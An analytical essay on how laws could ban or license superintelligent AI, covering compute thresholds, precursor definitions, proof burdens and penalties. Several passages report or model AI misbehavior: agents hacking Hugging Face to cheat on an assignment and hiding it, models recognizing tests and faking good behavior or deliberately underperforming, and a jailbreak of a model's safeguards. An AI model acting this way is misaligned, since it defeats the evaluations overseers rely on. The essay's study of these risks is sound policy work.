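The historical estimate may well be too slow for 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR was measuring what models can do, not how much compute a fixed ability requires. But if the halving time for that compute also fell by half, to four months, a requirement of 10^25 would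 fall to 1.6 × 10^23 in two years.

The five-year figures are a bigger problem for rules that rely on compute alone. On the eight-month estimate, 16 of the chips discussed above could do the work in about 40 days, and the draft treaty would let anyone keep roughly that many outside monitored facilities. The treaty tries to prevent this by restricting research that makes training more efficient, as well as the training itself. A country that adopted only a compute threshold would have to keep lowering it, and would eventually be regulating university laboratories and small companies.

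Drafters also have to decide which operations to count. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a large one, which can give the small model much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the law counts only the last training run, this method is an easy way around it. If the law counts everything that contributed, a company that trains on text from the internet could be responsible for operations that somebody else's model performed.

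### By precursor

Precursors let a law apply before superintelligence exists without relying entirely on a number. They are also the broadest part of both ban bills.

The Sanders–Casar bill, now numbered S. 5493, defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, Reason reports. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing or funding a system that displays even one of them, or from deploying it, even within the developer's own company. The six include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers, and the abilities Casar singled out when he unveiled the bill, such as deceiving humans.

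Reason, a libertarian magazine, tends to oppose new federal departments, but its main argument against the bill relies on the sponsors' own words. Their press release said that today's models can hack into computers by circumventing restrictions and can "automate research to build smarter AI." If so, the bill would outlaw products that the leading laboratories already have. The developers' best reply would be that a model that writes code for human researchers has not automated the research process, because that would mean automating all of it. But the bill also covers a system that greatly accelerates the process, so they would also have to show that today's models do not accelerate it "greatly."

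Deception is even easier to find. A model that can bluff in a card game or write a convincing fraudulent email can deceive humans, even if it never does. OpenAI's runaway agents used deception when they hacked the AI company Hugging Face for answers to an assignment and tried to hide the cheating, according to Axios. Read literally, the ban on precursors therefore covers models on sale today, probably including most of the capable ones.

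The sponsors may want this. Casar wrote "Ban RSI" on social media in November, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. He also suggested that the next Congress consider a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. According to Reason, the present bill uses the term once and never defines it. A narrower bill would need a definition, and if a court found that definition inadequate, the bill would not have the present bill's five other characteristics to rely on.

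ControlAI's draft divides precursors into resources, skills and accelerants. Resources are measurable inputs. The Home Secretary would have to list compute as one, and large suppliers would have to record who received it and for what purpose, but the draft sets no numerical limit. The listed skills are cyberattack, human manipulation, acquiring financial resources, and developing dangerous technology such as chemical or nuclear weapons. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The only accelerant the Home Secretary would have to list is automated AI research, and pursuing it would be a crime.

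The skills in the British draft are much narrower than the American characteristics. A system has a skill only if it can exercise that skill "independently," with no meaningful human direction. The definition of manipulation covers getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, so bluffing at cards would not count. It also mentions psychotic conditions and sustained social isolation, which suggests the drafters were thinking of existing chatbots.

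More importantly, the British draft forbids making the skills materially better, whereas the American bill forbids having a system that displays them. Under the British draft, a company could go on selling a model that was already good at hacking, but might commit an offense by training the next one to be better at it. Oddly, a company with a poor model could also break the law by improving it to a level that its larger rival had reached years before. The draft requires the burden of its precautions to be proportionate to the risk, which should help small companies somewhat.

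An improvement is "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would see a meaningful increase in the system's capacity, given the evidence available at the time. The Home Secretary could publish thresholds, but they would count as evidence rather than proof. So a developer that passed every official test could still lose in court if an expert persuaded the court that the improvement was material.

The definition of automated research has the opposite weakness. It applies only if AI influences the goals or methods of the research without a person specifying or approving them before each material stage. For skills, the draft specifies that nominal or perfunctory human involvement does not count as human control, but it has no such rule for research, so a company might comply by paying someone to approve the AI's plans without reading them. The clause also mistakenly refers to itself instead of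 the subsection before it. A parliamentary committee could easily fix both problems, but they show how hard this kind of definition is to write, even for people who care a great deal about it.

### How exact the line has to be

The lawyer on LessWrong accepts that courts usually cope with vague definitions, which are common in law. If a court wrongly decides that a killing was manslaughter rather than murder, the mistake is tragic but society survives it, whereas it might not survive a mistake about superintelligence. The lawyer also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, much as multinationals avoid tax. They would comply on paper, with audits to prove it, while building systems closer and closer to what is banned and treating the occasional fine as a business cost. A ban on AGI that companies evade by 80% has probably failed, even though a tax law evaded to the same extent would still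 raise some money.

The lawyer assumed that a ban would resemble the European Union's AI Act, which bans marketing or using certain harmful systems but not building them, and punishes violations mainly with fines. The bills of 2026 are much harsher and include prison for individuals, which gives executives a personal reason to stay well within the law. This reduces the danger that companies will build systems just short of the limit, but it makes a vague definition less fair, because people should be able to know beforehand what a criminal law forbids. Reason points out that the American penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could face prison after misjudging what a model would be able to do.

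American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened prison sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury." Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and guess how risky it was, and they kept reaching different answers. They would have to make a similar guess to decide whether a characteristic "could lead to" superintelligence, a technology that nobody has seen, so a defendant would surely cite the case.

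But the Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt laws that require judging whether someone's actual conduct created a substantial risk. This supports the standard reply to the lawyer, quoted in the post from another LessWrong writer, that the legal system "uses fuzzy definitions all the time." Juries decide whether drivers were reckless and whether doctors were negligent, even though nobody has listed every way to drive recklessly. ControlAI's draft borrows this approach with a test of what a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have done. Courts can apply that test if experts roughly agree on how risky a project was, but experts often disagree about the risks of superintelligence, so each side could find distinguished witnesses to support it.

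The lawyer would prefer to copy the precision of nuclear agreements, which use figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the plutonium and uranium figures to plan inspections, and the missile figures come from an arrangement under which governments review exports. These figures mark the point at which officials look more closely, so they are more like the trigger for a license than the definition in a ban. The lawyer suggests similar thresholds for abilities such as replicating autonomously or deceiving people systematically, but there is no comparable unit for measuring deception. Compute has a unit, but the lawyer considers it a blunt proxy that companies would soon learn to get around.

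Louis Kaplow, a professor of law and economics, argues in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules and standards differ in when the law gets its content. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because the legislature decides what is forbidden before anyone starts driving. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what counts as unreasonable. A good rule takes legislators more work to write, but saves drivers and judges work each time they apply it. Rules are therefore better for conduct that is common and much the same each time, and standards for conduct that is rare or varied.

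A standard enforced by courts is a poor way to prohibit superintelligence, although Kaplow's argument seems at first to favor one. Very large training runs are rare, and the technology changes so quickly that legislators in 2027 will know much less about the systems of 2030 than a court or regulator will know in 2030. However, a court usually decides what a standard forbids after the conduct has happened. That is tolerable for speeding, where the next driver learns from the case, but a ruling against building a superintelligence would come after somebody had built it.

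### Who has to answer the hard question

A license can avoid part of this problem by combining a rule with a standard. The rule sets when a developer must apply, and can be as simple as a threshold of 10^25 operations. The regulator then uses the standard to decide whom to approve. This lets a developer find out in advance whether its own project is allowed, without the legislature having to define a dangerous system exactly. Under a ban, nobody can apply for permission, so the developer has to work out from the statute whether its project is legal and may go to prison if it is wrong.

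False alarms also do less harm under a license than under a ban. Suppose that 50 planned models exceed a compute threshold and 2 of them are dangerous. A ban at that threshold also stops the 48 harmless models. A license makes their developers fill in forms and wait, which is annoying and sometimes expensive, but most of them should eventually get permission. Legislators can therefore set a lower threshold for a license than they would be willing to set for a ban, which leaves more room for a fall in the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Neither rule covers a dangerous model trained with less compute than the threshold.

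The drawback of leaving the definition to a regulator is that officials still have to write one. If nobody knows how to recognize a dangerous system, the regulator won't know either, and its officials may settle the question less openly than Congress would have. A ban's supporters can reasonably prefer to debate the definition once, in public, using wording that everyone can read.

Neither ban bill quite achieves this. ControlAI's draft delegates much of the definition: it leaves the Home Secretary to prescribe the precautions developers must take and lets the minister add new skills and accelerants with Parliament's approval. Sanders and Casar's bill puts more of the definition in the statute, where it is harder to correct. Its charter requirement would be fairly easy to apply, because a company can measure whether it has reached the 10^25 threshold. Its ban on precursors is probably so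 broad that prosecutors would have to overlook many products now on sale, or Congress would have to rewrite it.

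## Deciding when the restraint may be lifted

A legislature that has defined the forbidden systems still has to decide who may later permit them, and on what evidence. Ending a ban takes one decision, whereas licensing officials must decide on each applicant, which lets them learn as they go but gives them more chances to make a mistake.

### How each ban would end

Congress can repeal any statute, so the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill would last only until enough legislators wanted to end it. Evidence of safety would have no formal role in that decision.

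The bill would end its pause on advanced AI based on the state of the regulator rather than the technology. Stan reported that the new department must be fully staffed first, which could matter a great deal because large government departments nearly always have vacancies. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and issuing minimal rules.

The British draft by ControlAI has no license, exemption, expiry date or exit condition, so only repeal would end the ban. Under section 7, an intention to produce benefits would be no defense for someone who intentionally worked toward superintelligence. Under section 8, courts deciding whether a developer was reckless would consider its extra precautions, except those for managing a superintelligence rather than preventing one. Even an excellent plan for controlling its system would therefore give a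 developer little help in court. This makes sense if no such plan will be convincing for a long time. If one ever is, Parliament would have to notice and act, although a British government with a secure majority can repeal a law fairly quickly.

Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes an adjustable ban in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Nobody could train a model with more than about 10^27 operations, but an agency could raise or lower that cap. Raising it threefold is less risky than ending a ban, and the agency could watch the results before going further. Lowering it would be much harder, because companies would already have built data centers and products under the old cap. But the agency would have to lower it regularly to keep the ban equally strict, as with any compute threshold.

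### Measuring consensus and buy-in

The Statement on Superintelligence sets a higher bar than any of these proposals, requiring both scientific consensus and public buy-in. Researchers can measure both, but the results depend heavily on the method.

One method is to survey researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A law might lift the ban once nine in ten researchers put that chance below 10%. The 2023 responses were far from that threshold, and under such a rule a little over a tenth of researchers could have kept the ban in place indefinitely. A simple majority would be easier to reach, but the wording of the question could then have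 determined whether the ban was lifted.

Drafters would also have to choose whom to survey. AI companies employ many of the people who know the systems best, and those people may lose a lot of money if the ban continues. Leaving them out would make the survey more impartial but less well informed.

An official panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could replace the survey. But governments approve that panel's main summaries line by line and by consensus, so a single government can hold up a sentence. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues raises a similar problem. If the United States and China both had to agree before the treaty's council relaxed the rules, either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as being behind in AI. Supporters of a ban may welcome such vetoes because they make it harder to lift the ban too early, but they would also let one government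 block a well-founded decision to lift it.

Scientists can also agree without convincing the public, so the Statement's second condition can be harder to meet than its first. The Pew Research Center reported in 2015 that 88% of the scientists it surveyed thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Under a double condition like the Statement's, genetically modified food would still have been illegal. Keeping the ban in such a case may be right for superintelligence, since the public would bear the risk whether or not it trusted the experts.

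The simplest measure of public buy-in is a vote in the legislature, but legislatures can already repeal laws, so requiring one would add nothing. A referendum would add a direct public vote, but voters would have to judge a technical question after a short campaign. Neither would give a say to people in other countries, who would be exposed to the same danger.

### What an applicant would have to show

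Under most licensing laws, the applicant has to prove that it qualifies, so inconclusive evidence means the application is refused. This rule may matter more than any technical standard for superintelligence, where there is little evidence on either side. Max Tegmark had this rule in mind when he said developers should carry the burden of proof.

American constitutional law might shift the burden of proof to the regulator. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to prove that a film was unprotected by the First Amendment, decide promptly and get a quick ruling from a court. If courts treated the weights of an AI model as speech, developers could ask for the same protections. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them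 should include First Amendment protections either way. Deadlines, clear standards and appeals would be fairly easy to add to the MONITOR Act. Moving the burden of proof would change the Act's purpose, because the regulator could then stop only models it understood well enough to prove dangerous.

Whoever has the burden of proof, the argument would probably take the form of a safety case. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four kinds. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, or that it is trustworthy enough not to try. The fourth kind, which developers might have to use for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned trust. The first argument is the easiest to support, but it weakens as models improve. It cannot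 be made for a superintelligence that could overthrow a government, so an applicant would need one of the other three, which are all harder to test.

Testing is also limited by the number of trials. If a model commits no dangerous acts in 10,000 independent trials, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its rate of dangerous acts is below about 3 in 10,000. A popular model might carry out a million tasks a day, and at a rate of 3 in 10,000, 300 of them could go wrong. Most such failures would be minor, and the real rate might be far lower, but the tests alone could not show that it was. A developer would also need to explain in the safety case why the model behaves as it does, which nobody can yet do for the most capable systems.

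### When a model recognizes the test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Needham and colleagues examined that assumption in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by asking models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human baseline scored 0.92. Those models are now old, and their successors are unlikely to be worse at this.

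A model that recognizes a test does not necessarily cheat on it, but if dangerous models did, the test could become much less reliable. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 would behave dangerously in use, and safe models always pass. If the dangerous models do not recognize the test, it exposes 90 of them. The other 10 pass along with the 900 safe models, so about 1.1% of approved models are dangerous. If the dangerous models recognize the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, it exposes only 18. The other 82 pass, so about 8.4% of approved models are dangerous, though all have the same clean result.

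The possibility that a model is faking its behavior in tests weakens some safety cases more than others. It most weakens arguments from trustworthiness, which rely on good behavior that might be an act. It also weakens arguments from inability, because a model could deliberately do badly. It affects controls less, since engineers can design them on the assumption that the model is hostile, though they still have to test them against a model that is really trying to get past them. Present evaluations can therefore support a limited case, for example that a model adds little to what criminals can already do with other tools, but not a case that a superintelligence is safe because it has behaved well so far.

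### How small errors add up

A licensing regulator has to make many approvals, so an error rate that may seem acceptable for one can be too high overall. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of admitting a catastrophic system, the chance that twelve approvals admit at least one is 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. To keep the total risk across all twelve below 1%, the regulator would need an error rate of about 1 in 1,200 for each approval.

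The weakest assumption here is that errors are independent. A regulator that uses the same tests every time will tend to repeat its mistakes. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the tests share a flaw that gives each approval a 10% chance of admitting a catastrophic system, and that the tests are otherwise perfect. The average risk per approval is still 1%, but the risk over twelve approvals is about 7%, lower than if errors were independent. Because the errors are clustered, one near miss should make officials doubt everything they have approved. Later models are also more capable, which may raise the risk. If errors are independent but the risk starts at 1% and grows by a tenth with each approval, the total over twelve approvals is about 19%.

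| Assumption about the risk | Chance that at least one of twelve approvals admits a catastrophic system |
|---|---|
| 0.1% each time, independent | 1.2% |
| 1% each time, independent | 11.4% |
| 1% on average, from a possible flaw shared by all the tests | 7.2% |
| 1% at first, growing by a tenth each time | 19.4% |

A ban with an exit condition replaces these decisions with a single one, which may be more careful. But unless licensing replaces the ban when it ends, nobody checks each developer, so a mistaken consensus could allow all twelve systems at once.

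Keeping a ban too long could also mean that people die who might have been saved. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a superintelligence that worked as hoped would prevent a tenth of those deaths, or 6 million for each year it was available. Suppose also that a year of research would halve the risk of catastrophe per approval from 1% to 0.5%, which would cut the total risk over twelve approvals from 11.4% to 5.8%. Delaying by a year would then save more lives on average than it lost if the catastrophe would kill more than about 110 million people. The delay is therefore clearly justified if the danger is human extinction, but clearly not if it is an accident that would kill a million people.

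These numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends mostly on how much anyone learns during the year. If the ban also stops the research that would reduce the risk, as Dean Ball fears, the delay gives up the same benefits and achieves almost nothing. Those benefits may also be smaller than they look, because existing AI could provide some of them.

### The unofficial American licenses of 2026

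The United States has had something close to a licensing system for AI since June 2026, although Congress has not passed one. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the White House began work on an executive order. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes how officials canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and several technology leaders objected by telephone. Some critics feared that a voluntary review would become a license. Twelve days after the cancellation, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's period of early access from 90 days to 30.

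The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is dated 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models," using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may let the government help choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it creates no right that a developer could enforce in court.

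Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the order invoked none. But the Commerce Department already had the power to license exports. Under export law, giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group working on cyberdefense. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government did not give details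 of the security concern in its letter and had offered only verbal evidence. The company complied, but warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

The concern came from researchers at Amazon, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and accepted that the filter would also refuse harmless requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help with testing and a share of its computing power.

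On 26 June the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. The rest of the controls ended on 30 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a license was "no longer required," as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users regained access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the next day.

It is hard to say why the government gave its approval. Fortune (2026) reported in late June that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Anthropic later explained the new filter, but also said that testers at the Commerce Department's CAISI had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the original order looks like a mistake, unless officials cared about something besides the safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the order being seen as a mistake, and outsiders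 can't check whether it was one without a published standard.

OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, and calls this the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. According to RANE (2026), it said at the time that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. No law required OpenAI to wait for approval before a broad launch, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In early July the administration gave it what Axios described as a green light.

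### The framework that nobody may read

The administration finished its voluntary framework around the end of July and showed it to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. Several officials, rather than one agency, share the review. So a company can follow the framework closely and still not know whether its model is covered or who will decide.

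An official told The Next Web that the framework was unclassified but that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for a copy in August and then sued (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the two sides reached an agreement about the request. On 30 October the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records*, 2026). They included a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models." The government withheld it partly under the exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in the summer that the framework was unclassified.

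In October, Conner still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, and Anthropic had used it to test Fable 5.

Some secrecy is reasonable because developers could train a model to pass a test if they knew the questions, and a detailed list of dangerous hacking tasks would help hackers. Tillipman accepts this but distinguishes the test from the standard. A driving examiner can keep the route secret and still publish what counts as a failure. But the June order keeps the threshold secret as well as the questions.

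Speed is a better argument for discretion. Commerce stopped two models within hours, which no agency could do if it had to hold hearings first. If Fable 5 had been helping people attack hospitals, few would have complained about the short letter. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* strongly criticizes the president but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government handled an emergency order and an ordinary approval the same way, and kept its reasons private long after the urgency had passed.

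That leaves room for abuse that nobody could prove. The center imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic one, or holding back a model when the president's family had invested in its rival. There is no evidence that either has happened, but a refused company would have no published test to cite and no right to a remedy under the order. Semafor also reported concerns that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer, because they did not know what they would be agreeing to.

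After the episode, Anthropic and several other companies started to draft a standard for one part of the problem, which is judging how severe a technique for getting past a model's safeguards is. It would score how much the technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first measure if other models could do the same. Officials should be wary of adopting a standard that the regulated companies wrote, but they could at least publish a better one.

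The British ban bill sets stricter rules for emergency action than American practice does. Under section 29, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop at once, even if it had broken no law. But the order would have to state its grounds, including the evidence, and would expire within six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary would have to review it and give Parliament reasons. Congress could add the same requirements to the MONITOR Act or the SAFE draft, and they would delay the first order only by the time needed to write down the grounds and evidence. If Congress only made approval compulsory and left the standard in an unpublished framework, developers would need a license without knowing what they had to do to get one.

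## Detecting and punishing violations

To enforce a ban or a licensing system, officials have to notice a large training run, work out whether the law forbids it, prove the violation in court, and punish the developer enough to deter others. The two strategies need nearly the same equipment for the first step and differ more in the later ones.

### Finding the computers

The biggest AI data centers are hard to hide. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft treaty, says that companies usually announce them and that one Nvidia H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of these chips therefore uses as much electricity as a town, so officials could find it in a power company's records even if its owner didn't announce it.

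Electricity use is much less helpful for detecting small clusters. A thousand chips use about as much electricity as a thousand homes, and so do many ordinary factories. Yet a thousand chips could reach the treaty's upper limit of 10^24 operations in 12 days. A run of 10^27 operations would occupy 100,000 of the same chips for about 116 days. So the lower legislators set the computing threshold for a ban or a license, the less officials can learn from power bills.

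To detect small clusters, officials would need to know who has the chips. Scher estimates, while admitting this is speculative, that about three factories make the key component of all the leading AI chips, so inspectors could record new ones as they left. Chips that companies have already bought would be harder to track. Scher would require owners to report them and hopes that most would obey, but accepts that the United States, for example, would struggle to check whether owners in China had done so.

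ControlAI's draft bill would give much of the work of detecting violations to suppliers of computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the large ones, which would have to report their total capacity and their biggest customers. Every supplier would have to tell the government if it suspected that a customer was using its chips to break the law. Banks already have a similar duty for money laundering, and the British authorities receive more than 800,000 such reports a year, far more than they can investigate. Few customers rent thousands of AI chips, so this system should produce fewer, better reports.

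A licensing law needs the same records, because a developer that wants to avoid licensing won't apply. An agreement between countries needs them just as much. According to Roll Call, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called in September for an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards," without taking a side on whether to ban superintelligence.

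### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Once inspectors have found a cluster, they still have to find out what it is doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. Under a total ban on large training runs, they need to learn little else, because any run above the limit is a breach, whoever is responsible and whatever the purpose.

Training a model usually requires chips to exchange far more data than running it does. Scher therefore suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could still serve customers but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would not have to read a company's code. However, engineers may learn to train models well over slow connections. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training and running a model, since much of its computing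 goes into having the model produce answers.

Neither ban bill is this simple. ControlAI's draft sets no limit on compute, and the Sanders–Casar bill would let chartered companies train advanced systems after the pause. During the pause, any new run above 10^25 operations would be a violation. Afterwards, an inspector would have to check whether the company had a charter and whether the system had any forbidden characteristics, which is at least as hard as enforcing a license.

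Under a license, the inspector compares a training run with its permit, checking whether the developer used more compute than it declared or trained the model for a different purpose. This is more work than enforcing a total ban, but the inspector also has more information, since the regulator can refuse a permit to any company that won't hand over its records.

Inspectors could repeat small parts of a training run on their own computers and check that the results matched the developer's records. If the developer had falsified 5% of the records and inspectors repeated 60 randomly chosen parts, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false record (1 − 0.95^60). If it had falsified only 1%, the chance would be 45%. Inspectors would need the developer's code and data, and this method could not detect training runs on computers the developer never declared.

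Scher describes research on detecting violations as early-stage. Ideally, the chips themselves would report what they were running, but a government that owned them could tamper with them, and today's chips are not secure enough to prevent that. Until they are, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips.

In the United States, a license could make such access easier to get. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Biswell* (1972) that officials could inspect a licensed gun dealer's storeroom without a warrant, partly because anyone who accepts a federal license for such a closely regulated business knows that inspections come with it. Investigators looking for a banned project would normally need a warrant, and some evidence to get one.

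British legislators face fewer constitutional limits, and ControlAI's draft gives inspectors wide powers without a license. Inspectors could enter business premises at a reasonable time, without having to give notice, and could copy records and demand explanations. They could also make a company let them test its models, and forbid it to watch or record the tests so that it could not train the next model to pass them. The power of entry does not extend to private homes, even though a home garage could hold a small cluster.

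### Proving the offense

An unlicensed training run is the simplest case to prosecute. The prosecutor has to prove that the run took place, that it exceeded the threshold and that the developer had no permit. Depending on the statute, the developer's intentions may not matter. Under a ban on superintelligence, the prosecutor would also have to persuade a jury that the project met a disputed definition, and usually that the defendant was at least reckless.

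ControlAI's draft tries to make this easier. A court would treat a developer as reckless, unless there was evidence to the contrary, if the developer had ignored precautions that the Home Secretary prescribed and the failure was connected with the risk. Anyone partly responsible for someone else's offense would count as having committed it unless they showed that they had not meant to take part, could not reasonably have known, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. That is a heavy burden for a junior engineer who faces a possible life sentence. A British court might soften the clause, as the House of Lords did in *R v Lambert* (2001), when it interpreted a similar provision on drugs as requiring defendants only to raise some evidence in their favor.

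Violations of a ban can be as easy to prove as violations of a license if the ban forbids something measurable. A prosecutor enforcing the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations would need to show only how much computing the developer had done. Licensing laws produce some hard cases, especially when a licensed company has lied about its product. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. American regulators certified such cars for years before researchers measured the exhaust on the road in 2014. But the false statements Volkswagen had made to get its certificates helped prosecutors, and the company pleaded guilty in 2017.

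### The penalties on offer

The proposed bans would punish developers much more severely than the testing bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal or the laws that New York and the European Union have passed.

| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty for a company, unless stated | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's draft | £18 million or 10% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater; up to 5% of average daily turnover for each further day; forfeiture | Life |
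| Sanders–Casar bill | Dissolution | 20 years |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | A minimum of $1 million a day | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of the preceding year's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | None |

The New York and European laws mostly punish a failure to publish, report or assess something, so their drafters had less reason to be harsh. The daily minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, whose text appears on Congress.wiki, would apply to developers that refused to take part in testing and to those that deployed a system without complying. A court could presumably exceed it.

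The forfeiture clause in ControlAI's draft may be harsher than its fines. After a conviction, the court would have to confiscate everything relevant to the offense and order it destroyed unless investigators needed it. This includes the model, all its copies, and "hardware, computing infrastructure, and specialised equipment." A judge could have to order the destruction of a data center worth billions of pounds, possibly one that a cloud company had rented out in good faith. This result is probably unintended. Erasing the model and selling the computers would be more sensible.

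The same draft sets an oddly lenient maximum of two years in prison for obstructing an inspector or giving false information. An executive who expected an inspection to reveal a crime punishable by life imprisonment would be better off obstructing it. British drunk-driving law avoids this problem by giving drivers who refuse to provide a sample the same maximum sentence as those who fail the test. The draft also contains a wrong cross-reference, which attaches the penalty for ignoring the prescribed precautions to the wrong subsection.

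Sanders and Casar would use what they call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. No company could treat that as a business expense, but a court could not easily undo it. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm was left. Prosecutors became warier of charging large companies after that, and they would probably be even more reluctant to dissolve one whose software hospitals and the army were using.

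### When a fine is too small to deter

The economist Gary Becker proposed in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a would-be offender compares the gain from a crime with the penalty, allowing for the chance of getting away with it. If G is the gain, F the fine and p the probability of having to pay it, the fine deters a purely self-interested company when p × F is greater than G. A company that expected to gain $10 billion and thought it had an even chance of punishment would go ahead unless the fine was more than $20 billion.

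Existing fines fall far short of that for a company like Anthropic. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, Fortune reported. Multiplying the earlier figure by four gives a rough estimate of $5.6 billion for all of 2025. The British draft bases its fine on the year before the offense, so the initial fine for an offense in 2026 could be at most about $560 million, or three days of revenue at the third-quarter rate. At that rate, a European fine of 3% of the 2025 revenue, $168 million, would be less than one day's revenue, and New York's $1 million fine would be about eight minutes' revenue.

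ControlAI's daily fine could be as much as 5% of average daily turnover for as long as the offense continued. A company could treat this as a 5% tax on its revenue, well worth paying for a product that doubled its sales.

Basing the fine on current revenue would help, but not enough. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue corresponds to $68 billion a year, and 10% of that is $6.8 billion. With an even chance of punishment, a fine of that size would deter only violations the company expected to be worth less than $3.4 billion. Even if punishment is certain, a fine of 10% of revenue cannot deter a violation worth more than 10% of revenue.

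Turnover fines also affect companies unevenly. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in about $400 billion in 2025, mostly from advertising, so its maximum fine for the same offense under the British draft would be around $40 billion. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, whose stated purpose is to build safe superintelligence, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had nothing to sell. A company without turnover would face an initial fine of no more than £18 million under the draft, even if it were trying to build what the draft forbids.

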